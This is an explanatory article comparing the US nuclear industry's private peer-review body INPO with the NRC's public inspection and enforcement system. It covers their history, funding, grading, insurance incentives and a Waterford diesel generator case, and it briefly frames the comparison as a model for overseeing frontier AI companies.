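# INPO's Confidential Plant Evaluations and the NRC's Public Enforcement: The Record, and the Case for Copying It in Frontier AI

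## Why did US nuclear plants get a second, private overseer?

Two organisations oversee the safety of nuclear power plants in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that licenses plants, writes the rules they run under, inspects them and fines companies that break the rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body in Atlanta, which the country's nuclear utilities founded in 1979 and still fund. INPO has no legal authority. Its teams visit each plant, judge how well it runs and tell the owner what they found, but their reports are not public. Anyone who wants to copy this arrangement for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them) first needs to know why an industry that already had one overseer set up another.

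The NRC was still new in 1979. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which one critic compared to letting the fox guard the henhouse (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Congress split that agency in 1974, and the NRC opened the following January with a mandate limited to safety. The company that holds a plant's NRC licence, known as the licensee, runs the plant and has the main responsibility for its safety, rather than the NRC or INPO. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, sets out this principle.

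### The accident and the inquiry

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control panel did not show this clearly. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant and cut the flow to a trickle. By the time experts understood the problem and flooded the core, about half of it had melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Studies of the surrounding population over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident. Even so, about 144,000 people left the area, many after news that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. The vessel held too little oxygen for that to happen.

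A fairly minor mechanical fault led to the damage at Three Mile Island, largely because the operators' training had not prepared them for it. Regulators and industry had expected a loss of coolant to come from a break in a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, Walker and Wellock note, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. Its report that October harshly criticised both the regulator and the industry. It found that the NRC focused on licensing and gave too little attention to plants already running. Even the licensing was seriously incomplete, because applicants had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently, as they had at Three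 Mile Island. Inspectors often relied on the plants' own records and made no independent evaluation. The agency collected vast amounts of data on plant performance but had no systematic method of searching it for warnings. It concentrated on equipment, and the branch that monitored operator training was weak and understaffed.

The industry had mistaken compliance for safety. The Kemeny Commission thought the sheer volume of regulation had encouraged this by focusing managers on meeting the rules rather than on safety more broadly. If so, more rules alone would not solve the problem and might make it worse. The Commission still wanted strict rules, enforced by a rebuilt NRC under a single administrator, though the NRC ultimately kept its panel of commissioners. It also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations of every plant and a network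 for quickly sharing news of operating problems among companies. It suggested that this work might go to the "recently created" INPO, which the utilities had set up before the Commission made its recommendations.

### A standard above the legal minimum

INPO's chairman, William Lee, told the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting in March 1980 that the idea dated to April and May of 1979, within weeks of the accident. The NRC's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), is the best record of what the founders thought they were building. In it, Lee conceded outright the inquiry's main charge that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

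The new body had a budget of $11 million for 1980, which it raised from the utilities. Each company paid one share for joining, one for each site and half a share for each reactor. At the quoted price of roughly $39,000 a share, the owner of a single site with two reactors owed about $117,000. By the date of the meeting, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid and none had refused. The president, Eugene Wilkinson, was chosen from 107 candidates. He was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* and had helped set up the Navy's inspection teams. He had a staff of 36 that March, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

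An NRC rule sets a legal minimum. Wilkinson proposed to measure plants against INPO's "benchmarks of excellence", which would describe the best performance found anywhere in the industry and rise as the best plants improved. Almost every plant would therefore fall short somewhere, so the benchmarks would show plants where to improve but would be awkward to enforce. Wilkinson argued from his years as an operator that a manager who sets the standard at 90 per cent will not get 90 per cent.

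Peter Bradford, one of the NRC's commissioners, worried about what a plant would do when INPO's inspectors and the NRC's disagreed. If two bodies set limits on emissions, anyone can see which limit is stricter, but INPO meant to judge management, training and the conduct of operators, where one way of working may differ from the NRC's without being better or worse. Wilkinson pointed to the Navy's long experience with such inspections and said that the first few reports might reassure Bradford. That was a reasonable answer in March 1980, when only one trial evaluation had been done, but it did not settle the matter.

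The NRC already accepted the engineering code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers as satisfying its own requirements for equipment. In INPO's first year, its founders suggested that if INPO proved itself, the commissioners might one day treat its approval the same way for the human side of running a plant. They added that this was not INPO's purpose, but they had raised the possibility that the private overseer might come to stand in for the public one.

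### Why utilities agreed to judge one another

A utility that joined INPO had to let employees of other power companies inspect its plants and criticize what they found. Utilities accepted this because each could suffer for the others' mistakes, a predicament usually called being "hostages of each other," after the title of Rees's book. The strong version of this belief is that one bad accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere. INPO rests on that premise, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), and every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

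Events after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island only partly support the premise. The damage did spread beyond one reactor. The NRC stopped granting operating licences to new plants and issued no full-power licence until August 1980. Three Mile Island's other reactor, which had been shut for refuelling and was unharmed, did not get permission to restart until 1985. For the first time, a poll found more people against building new reactors than for it. But the same round of polling showed no public wish to close existing plants, and utilities had placed their last orders for new reactors in 1978, before the accident. Germany offers stronger evidence for the fear, because the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan spurred it to give up nuclear power altogether. A utility with billions of dollars invested in reactors had reason to care how other utilities ran theirs, even if it thought such an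 outcome unlikely.

Federal law gives owners a second reason to care about safety at each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each site must carry the largest liability policy available, which the insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers currently sets at $500 million. If an accident's damage to the public exceeds that amount, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, regardless of whose plant had the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the current limit at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with 95 reactors participating.

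Suppose a company runs ten reactors well, and an accident at another company's plant costs the public $5 billion. The accident site's own insurance policy covers the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion comes from a layer shared by 95 reactors, at about $47 million each, so the company owes $474 million. In an accident bad enough to exhaust the shared layer, it would owe $158 million per reactor, or $1.58 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge could bring that to $1.66 billion. The law limits collection to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the company would pay up to $247 million annually for a little over six years. The Congressional Research Service reckons that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would draw on the shared layer three times. On that reading, the company could owe nearly $5 billion.

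The company cannot lower its share of any given bill by running its own plants well. It can reduce its exposure only by making accidents less likely at every plant, including those it does not own. An organisation that inspects all of them is an obvious way to try.

It is harder to say how much the shared payment contributed to INPO's founding. No US accident has triggered it. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. The limits were also much lower in 1979 than they are now. The payment probably explains why owners want INPO to continue better than it explains why they rushed to create it.

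In 1980 the industry was also setting up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to help utilities buy replacement electricity after an accident. Its members would owe extra premiums if one of them had a large claim. One of the INPO delegation told the commissioners that, as a member of the insurer, he wanted to be sure his colleagues were "just as good as I am". NEIL has since become more important to plant owners, because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, and NEIL is the only company that currently provides it.

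Utilities also have a commercial motive to learn from their peers how to avoid scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, even when no accident is involved. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

Companies that have no reactors running feel these pressures much less. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit. Some newcomers outside the pilot, including TerraPower and X-energy, had already joined. The pilot firms' hesitation fits the idea that a sense of shared fate holds INPO together, because a firm whose reactors are mostly still designs has little to lose yet from another company's accident.

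### The two overseers side by side

Plant owners fund both the NRC and INPO. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) restates the agency's legal duty to recover about 100 per cent of its budget, less some excluded items, from its licensees and applicants. Licensees must pay the NRC, whereas INPO membership is voluntary.

The NRC and INPO draw their inspectors from different places. The NRC uses its own employees, including resident inspectors, who work permanently at one plant. After Three Mile Island, the agency decided to station at least two at every site. INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than anything his agency does. Nieh knows INPO from the inside and may feel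 some loyalty to it. The trade magazine Nuclear News reported in August 2025 that he had been working there, on loan from a utility, when the president nominated him to the NRC.

INPO originally planned to let each utility decide whether to publish its own evaluation. Its founders told the NRC this in March 1980 and said that every company they had asked intended to publish. By the time GAO wrote *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the evaluations were confidential. They went to member utilities and NEIL, and the NRC's resident inspectors could read them but not take them away. The table relies on GAO's account for who sees INPO's results and what each body can do about a bad one.

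| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The legal minimum | The best practice in the industry |
| Who pays | Licensees and applicants, through compulsory fees | Member utilities, through assessments |
| Who inspects | Federal employees, including resident inspectors | INPO staff and borrowed utility employees |
| Who sees the result | Anyone | Member utilities and NEIL; NRC resident inspectors may read it on site |
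| What follows from a bad one | Notices of violation, fines and, at the extreme, loss of the licence | Pressure from other utilities, with no legal penalty |

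## How does INPO evaluate a plant and make its owner act?

A full INPO evaluation takes about a year from the first planning meeting to the final report, but the team spends only two weeks at the plant. The most detailed timetable comes from Huang (2013), *派駐美國核能運轉協會(INPO)擔任連絡工程師*, a report in Chinese to the Taiwan Power Company on eighteen months as the company's liaison engineer at INPO in Atlanta. Huang joined several evaluation teams during that posting, which ended in March 2013. INPO has since changed how often it sends a full team, but its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), part of the latest US national report, suggests that a full team's work has changed little.

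### The standards and the team

Evaluators work from INPO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, a set of standards first used in 1980. The current edition covers 15 areas. Some are single departments, such as maintenance or chemistry, and others concern the whole plant, such as the quality of its managers or how well it learns from mistakes. INPO publishes the current edition jointly with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international body that operators set up after the Chernobyl accident. INPO also runs WANO's Atlanta centre, so a full evaluation of an American plant also counts as a WANO peer review. Utilities help to write the standards, but INPO makes no allowance for one company's difficulties in meeting them, even if a labour agreement stands in the way.

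A full team has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that one visit. This breakdown comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The visiting peers cannot work for the utility under inspection. Since 1994, however, teams have included a "host peer" from the plant itself, according to Huang.

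A maintenance manager borrowed from another utility as an inspector knows what good maintenance looks like and takes new ideas home afterwards. But INPO will visit that manager's own plant within a couple of years, perhaps with an inspector who works at the plant now under review, so the manager has a reason to be lenient. The permanent staff are presumably the main check on this leniency. INPO matches their pay to industry salaries so that it can hire people who know at least as much as those they judge.

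In January 2025 INPO had about 305 permanent employees, or about 375 people including those on loan. Its operating budget was about $110 million. It expected to borrow another 650 people that year for short assignments. Place's figures a year later were slightly lower.

### One evaluation, step by step

INPO picks the team and contacts the plant six months before the main visit. A month later it asks the plant for data. The team's manager visits about six weeks ahead, and about a month ahead evaluators watch the control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO also sends people to observe the plant during its busiest periods, such as refuelling shutdowns, because the main visit may fall in a quiet one. In the last two weeks the team analyses the data and decides which areas to examine most closely.

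For the next two weeks the evaluators watch people work, walk round the plant and interview staff. They meet as a team every day. They also brief the managers of the departments they are examining, so a manager who thinks an evaluator has misread something can object while both can still go and look. INPO gives new evaluators courses on interviewing and difficult conversations. On the second Friday the team briefs the head of the plant.

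The evaluators record strengths and weaknesses. They write up a serious weakness as an "area for improvement", which explains how and why the plant falls short of the standard. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists.

Huang's notes give an idea of what an evaluator notices. At Vermont Yankee in March 2012, Huang found excellent results and many employees with more than 30 years' service, but some departments did not fully follow written procedures and were lax about temporary changes to equipment. At the Byron plant in Illinois that December, the heads of engineering changed often, and Huang suspected that the plant relied too much on its suppliers for large design changes. These are one visitor's impressions, not INPO's findings. They describe habits that might cause trouble years later and are hard to write a rule against. The public can read them only because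 Taiwan posts its officials' travel reports online.

After the visit, the team spends about a week writing its report and perhaps another reviewing it with INPO's president. About five weeks after the visit, INPO gives the results to the utility's chief executive in person at the exit meeting. Team members often add subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance, and INPO concedes that these are often intuitive. A chief executive can act on such hunches, but a public agency that might have to defend its statements in court would find it much harder to offer them.

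INPO issues an interim report about seven weeks after the visit and the final report after about six months. The utility states in writing what it will do about each problem, and INPO later checks whether it did. Evaluators also note when a finding is related to one from either of the previous two evaluations, so a plant cannot easily present an old problem as new.

### From periodic visits to constant monitoring

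GAO found that INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months in 1991. By the time of the oil spill commission's study, the interval was 24 months. INPO still visits about every two years, but full evaluations now alternate with smaller "continuum site visits", which it introduced in 2021. The basic team for a continuum visit is four people, and INPO adds more if the plant's recent performance calls for it. INPO may therefore send a full team to a strong plant only once every four years.

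Since late 2014, INPO has also monitored every plant between visits, using operating data that the plants send in each month. Each INPO "monitoring leader" covers about six plants, watches for early signs of decline and sends each plant's managers a written summary twice a quarter. If a plant's performance declines, the monitoring leader works out a plan with its managers without waiting for the next visit.

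Since 2021 INPO has also sorted plants by how much attention they need. It considers how well a plant runs now and whether its habits suggest that this performance will last. The best plants go into a category called Monitoring, where contact with INPO is routine. Plants with some weaknesses go into Augmented Monitoring and must have a detailed improvement plan. Those that pose a higher risk to the industry go into Full Monitoring, because INPO thinks they generally cannot recover without outside help. The worst of these may also be labelled Special Focus. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that just under 70 per cent of stations, including the foreign ones INPO looks after for WANO, were in Monitoring. INPO wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030.

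This lets INPO concentrate on the plants most likely to get into trouble. It also makes INPO more dependent on what plants report about themselves, and numbers can be a poor guide once people have a reason to make them look good. INPO also assigns the categories used for the 90 per cent target, so it could reach the target either by improving weak plants or by judging them more leniently. Outsiders who cannot see each plant's results cannot tell which has happened.

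INPO also evaluates the companies' head offices every six years, with a follow-up after two and a half to three years. Decisions made there about large modifications, staffing and suppliers can weaken a plant whose own managers are doing well. Place told Gallier that the NRC does not typically look at corporate performance.

### The grade

Each evaluation ends with a single grade from 1 (best) to 5. The table gives Huang's description of each grade, in translation, and the oil spill commission's estimate of how many sites held that grade in about 2010.

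| Grade | Meaning | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent overall; most areas meet the industry's standards of excellence; no significant weaknesses | About 40% |
| 2 | Exemplary overall; many areas meet those standards; no significant weaknesses | 40–50% |
| 3 | Broadly in line with the industry's high standards; many areas need improvement; some weaknesses may be significant | 10–15%, together with grade 4 |
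| 4 | Acceptable overall; many areas need improvement; significant weaknesses in many of them | See grade 3 |
| 5 | Below what the industry accepts; the margin of safety is shrinking; managers must act at once | None since the late 1980s |

Even a 4 counts as acceptable, so most of the scale measures how far a plant exceeds the minimum. There were 66 sites at the time, so between seven and ten had a 3 or a 4.

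INPO cannot order a shutdown, though the oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers one. Huang's definition of the grade calls for immediate action by managers and special help for the plant, and does not mention closure. The commission probably meant that INPO would press the owner until it stopped the reactor. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a talk by Wallace (2011), a former vice chairman of the utility Constellation Energy, fits this reading. It lists pressure that can lead to shutdown among the ways INPO holds members to account.

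Few people learn a plant's grade. They include the company's chief executive, the plant's managers, and NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer. When INPO shares a useful lesson from an evaluation with the rest of the industry, it removes the plant's name. However, INPO reveals every grade to one group of outsiders.

### A private room of chief executives

INPO holds a conference for the heads of its member utilities each year, usually in November. There, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives, without their staff, and tells them every site's grade. There were 26 chief executives at the time of the oil spill commission's study, and INPO now has 22 members. A chief executive with a plant graded 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. Those with low grades typically then tell the others what they are doing about the causes. At a larger dinner, INPO announces and congratulates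 only the plants graded 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared that to receiving an Academy Award.

Attendance at the private meeting on evaluations is compulsory, Claims Journal reported in August 2010. Jim von Suskil, a nuclear executive at NRG Energy, said the heads of weak plants face real challenges there from the other attendees over what they have done and what resulted. The commission wrote that the meeting is not intended to shame anyone, but it seems likely to. If the other attendees see a company taking too much risk, they may also lend it people to help it recover.

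Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, is a good example of how this affects a chief executive's attention. His group ran dozens of power stations, including a nuclear plant with two reactors. He told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at those reactors, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. When the head of INPO rang, he said, "you call him back immediately". That attention helps a plant manager who needs money for repairs.

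Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the main study of this peer pressure, calls the system "communitarian regulation" and devotes a chapter to "industrial morality". Both terms suggest that the pressure involves more than embarrassment. The oil spill commission similarly noted that INPO's standards spell out what a responsible person in each job does. To managers who have accepted that idea, a low grade means that they have let down the rest of the industry as well as their own plant.

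Most people who have described these meetings took part in the system and think well of it. The commission heard from INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, and its chairman emeritus, Zack Pate, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Their accounts are good evidence of how the pressure works, but weaker evidence of how often chief executives ignore it, since companies that resisted have little reason to talk about it.

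### When a plant does not improve

INPO first responds to a weak plant by sending more people and meeting the managers more often, and it can require a recovery plan. When Huang worked there, the Special Focus programme had an oversight committee for struggling plants, and INPO reported their progress to its own board and to the industry's chief executives. INPO's staff acknowledged that even this had failed in notable cases.

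If a utility is unwilling or unable to fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and, if that fails, to the utility's board. INPO has also had utilities appear before its own board, which consists mostly of the heads of other utilities. The last step in its written policy is to suspend the company's membership. By INPO's account, every company with a licence to build or run a US nuclear plant has been a member continuously, which implies that INPO has never suspended one.

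Wallace also lists leadership changes among the possible results. People in the industry remember Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's letters and criticism helped force out several of the owner's top executives in 1988. Until then it was not obvious that INPO could bring down the management of a large utility.

INPO's authority comes from the chief executives of the utilities whose plants it grades. They sit on the board that elects its president and approves its budget, so if enough of them wanted gentler evaluations, they could have them. The early record is somewhat reassuring. Wallace says that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that it emerged with more authority after a review by senior executives. But INPO has only 22 members now, whereas 64 companies were eligible to join in 1980, and the largest owners pay the most in dues. INPO could find it harder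 to win a dispute with one of those owners today than with one company among 60.

### What the insurer adds

A company suspended from INPO would no longer have to accept its inspections, but it could lose its insurance from NEIL, which expects every company it covers to be an active INPO member. A company that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No company had left when the oil spill commission looked into it, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping any that did. Since only NEIL currently sells the clean-up insurance that the NRC requires, a utility that lost its cover would have trouble meeting the conditions for running a reactor. INPO membership is therefore close to compulsory for a company that already owns a nuclear plant, although the law doesn't require it.

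NEIL also charges sites with top INPO ratings lower premiums than sites with poor ones, and Wallace says the rating affects the cover too. The oil spill commission called the financial incentive to follow INPO's recommendations "tremendous". Neither the commission nor INPO gives premium figures, so it is hard to say how much of that incentive comes from the discount. The threat of losing cover altogether probably accounts for more of it. NEIL has its own nuclear engineers to help prevent losses, so it does not have to rely on INPO's assessment of a plant.

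NEIL's other members have money at stake too. Captive International (2019) quoted a ratings agency's view that NEIL insures essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities. If NEIL runs short after a large loss, it can demand up to ten times the annual premium from each member. A company with a hypothetical premium of $3 million a year could owe another $30 million because of damage at another company's plant. To ensure that members could pay, NEIL requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral, according to Captive International's *nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. NEIL has never made such a demand, but the possibility gives a chief executive listening to the grades in the private room a direct financial reason to worry about another company's 4.

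Accounts differ on how much NEIL can see. GAO found in 1991 that NEIL received the evaluation reports. The oil spill commission wrote twenty years later that NEIL could view the ratings at INPO's office at least once a year but could not have copies. INPO now says its members have told it to make copies of the reports and other data available to NEIL. The practice may have changed, or the commission may have meant only the list of grades.

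### Event reports and training

Evaluations take up much of INPO's effort but are too infrequent to warn one plant about a recent problem at another, so INPO also issues event reports. Members must tell INPO about events from which others might learn, within six business days for the most urgent and within 30 or 90 days for the rest. INPO's staff screen each event and, if it matters beyond a single plant, send out a report at one of four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every member must act on, and evaluators check at the next visit whether the plant's response has worked. Level 3 and 4 reports are for information only.

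A case from 1989, when the system had a different name, illustrates its speed. That June, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear the fault put a jumper cable in the wrong place, two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the company shut the reactor down. INPO sent the industry a report on 27 September. GAO found that NRC staff did not identify a need for their own notice until December.

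INPO also uses these reports to respond to trends. In 2016 it saw a worrying rise in events involving reactor operators and then issued a Level 1 report, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*. INPO credits the report with reversing the trend. It may be right, but it issues such reports when performance has been unusually bad, so some of the improvement might have come anyway.

INPO also accredits training through a separate process. A utility first assesses its own training programme, and then an INPO team visits. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board makes the decision. It is a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and non-nuclear industrial training, together with people nominated by the NRC. Five of them sit on each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. This makes training decisions more independent of the industry than plant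 grades are.

The board can renew a programme's accreditation for six years, put the programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation. Probation or loss of accreditation also triggers INPO's own escalation, which can bring a training failure before the utility's board of directors.

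## What does the NRC inspect, publish and punish?

The NRC oversees operating plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, in use since April 2000. Its inspectors look for failures to meet a requirement or standard, rank the significant ones by how much they threatened safety, and publish most of what they find.

The NRC earlier used an approach closer to INPO's. From 1980 until the late 1990s, under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, its managers gave each plant public marks from 1 (best) to 3 in areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), by NRC staff, reports that critics thought the process inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. A utility had good reason to dispute a published mark that rested on an official's opinion of its managers. INPO's grade also rests on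 opinion, and it has probably lasted partly because the public never sees it.

### How a problem gets a colour

The NRC divides a plant's work into three performance areas, which it splits into seven "cornerstones". The four for reactor safety are preventing events that could start an accident, maintaining the systems that respond to accidents, keeping the barriers around radioactive material intact, and preparing for emergencies. Radiation safety has two, one for workers and one for the public. Security has one, which is protecting the plant from sabotage and intruders.

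The NRC gives every plant a minimum set of checks in all seven, called the baseline inspection. In early 2026 this took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, about one full-time employee's working year. Changes made or planned since 2025 will cut that by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Resident inspectors do part of the work and specialists from the NRC's regional offices do the rest. With so few hours, they can only sample, for example by walking round one safety system or reading a few maintenance records.

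An inspector who spots a possible problem first decides whether it is what the NRC calls a performance deficiency. A problem qualifies if it happened because the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard, and if the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The law firm Morgan Lewis sets out this test in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

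A dangerous failure can therefore go without a finding if the NRC does not think the licensee was at fault. In 2023 an emergency diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC first proposed a serious finding, but after reviewing the company's analysis it accepted that there was no performance deficiency. Its risk analysts still calculated that the failure had raised the chance of core damage at one of the two reactors by about 1 in 100,000, according to Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

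The inspector next decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. The licensee must still correct a minor violation, but the NRC does not count it as a finding. This decision has been the most subjective step. The NRC's regional offices once recorded very different numbers of low-level findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but the agency never repeated the training and many inspectors have since left. In May 2026 the NRC introduced more specific questions and numerical thresholds. For example, a deficiency is now minor if the fault left a safety system fully able to do its job, and a green finding if the system could do its job only after repairs or a fresh analysis.

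The NRC records every deficiency that is more than minor as a finding and gives it a colour. For equipment that prevents or limits accidents, the colour usually depends on how much the deficiency raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 is white, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The NRC uses other criteria where core damage is a poor measure, as in emergency planning. In December 2025 it issued a white finding to the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee over broken loudspeakers in the public address system.

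Plants also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned scrams, which are rated on the same colour scale. The NRC combines these with the findings in a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to watch each reactor.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Nothing worse than green | Baseline inspection only |
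| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two whites | Checks that the licensee has understood and fixed the causes |
| 3. Degraded Performance | Three whites in one performance area, or one yellow | Makes a broader inspection and its own check for related problems |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | One red, several yellows or a long-running problem | Inspects the whole plant, including its safety culture, and usually issues formal demands |
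| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC loses confidence that the plant can run safely | Keeps the reactor shut |

Anyone can look up a reactor's column. NucNet reported that at the end of 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the first column and five were in the second. The main exception to this openness is security findings, whose details the NRC has withheld since 2004 to avoid helping an attacker.

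### Fines, orders and prosecution

The NRC usually assigns a finding a colour instead of fining the licensee. If a white, yellow or red finding involves a broken rule, the NRC sends the licensee a notice of violation and relies on closer inspection to get the problem fixed. Most green findings lead to a "non-cited" violation, which requires no formal reply as long as the plant enters the problem in its corrective action programme, its own system for recording and fixing problems.

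Colours don't suit some misconduct. An employee who lies to an inspector, for example, may not measurably raise the risk of core damage. The NRC handles such cases through an older system, "traditional enforcement", with severity levels from I (the worst) to IV. Violations that are wilful, hamper the NRC's oversight or lead to actual or potential harm can go through both systems. In March 2025 the NRC issued a Level III violation to Arkansas Nuclear One because an operator on duty in the control room had repeatedly browsed websites unrelated to work.

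The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, which the NRC left unchanged in *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That is not much to a utility. A simple scram costs about $10 million, as much as the maximum fine for a single violation lasting 27 days.

In 2025 the NRC proposed $203,400 in fines across 12 cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). That total is less than the maximum fine for one violation on one day, and it covers everyone the NRC licenses, including users of radioactive materials. The agency's list, *2025 Reactor Actions*, has seven entries for power plants, none of which mentions a fine.

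Orders are a much stronger threat. The NRC can order a licensee to change how it runs a plant, and it can suspend or revoke the licence, which leaves the reactor unable to run and earning nothing. Some orders are negotiated. In 2025 the NRC identified six apparent violations at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, all connected with a reactor vessel valve that was in the wrong position. After two days of mediation that June, the licensee agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions, which the NRC wrote into a binding order. In return, the NRC dropped the citations and any fine.

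If NRC investigators find evidence that someone broke the rules deliberately, the agency can refer the case to the Department of Justice, which can prosecute companies and individuals.

### What plants must report

With so few inspection hours, the NRC depends heavily on what licensees tell it. They must phone the agency about significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event. For many events, they must also send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days. The NRC publishes both the phone notifications and the written reports.

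At 12:33 p.m. on 16 June 2024, the reactor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down automatically while running at 93 per cent power. The NRC published the company's own account in its *Event Notification Report for June 16, 2024* (2024), including that a feedwater pump had stopped and that the company did not yet know the cause of the shutdown.

Licensees must also give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in every respect that matters. A false maintenance record can be a violation even if the equipment works. Late reporting is also a violation. In 2024 NRC inspectors recorded a Level IV violation at one plant because it had not told the agency within eight hours about a condition that could have disabled a safety function.

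According to Hunter's analysis, licensees filed 165 written reports in 2024, and NRC analysts screened them for "precursors", events or faults that raised the chance of core damage by at least about 1 in a million. They found nine. A tenth, also at Waterford, came to light only through an inspection, because the licensee had filed no event report on it.

### One white finding from start to finish

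Waterford has emergency diesel generators to power its safety systems if the electricity grid fails. On 9 October 2024, one of them stopped less than three hours into a 24-hour test by the plant's owner, Entergy. A screw had worked its way out of the linkage between the fuel supply and the governor, which controls the engine's speed. Nothing about the failure seems to have been published for the next six months.

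| Date | What happened | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The NRC proposed a white finding | The inspection report |
| 21 May 2025 | Entergy argued its case at a public conference | A press release on 13 May; both sides' presentations on 29 May |
| 5 June 2025 | The NRC made the white finding final and moved the reactor to column 2 | The decision letter and notice of violation |
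| 7 July 2025 | Entergy replied | The ten-page reply |
| 22–26 September 2025 | Two inspectors reviewed the causes and repairs, and the NRC closed the finding | Nothing yet |
| 16 December 2025 | The NRC reported on that inspection | The report, which the NRC reissued in January 2026 to list the notice of violation as closed |

People attending the conference could put questions to the NRC's staff, but the NRC did not invite comments on what it should decide.

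Entergy accepted that its maintenance instructions had been inadequate. They left out the checks needed to make sure that the linkage was tight and moved freely. But Entergy disputed how long the generator had been unable to do its job. It had commissioned laboratory tests, and in its *Reply to a Notice of Violation, EAF-RIV-2025-0090* (2025) it argued that the screw had not fully lost its grip until 7 October, so the generator had been unreliable for 3.53 days.

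The NRC called this plausible but not conclusive in its decision letter, *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025). The screw had come out completely in only two of about a dozen trials, and the test rig did not reproduce all the conditions in a running engine. The agency relied instead on how many hours the engine had run since maintenance in January, which gave a period of about 94 days.

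The NRC's estimate of added risk is proportional to how long a fault lasts, so Entergy's figure for the duration would have made the estimate about 27 times smaller. The white band covers only a tenfold range, so that reduction would have turned any white finding green. Entergy repeated its objections in its reply but did not appeal. By September, it had adopted the 94-day figure in its own investigation.

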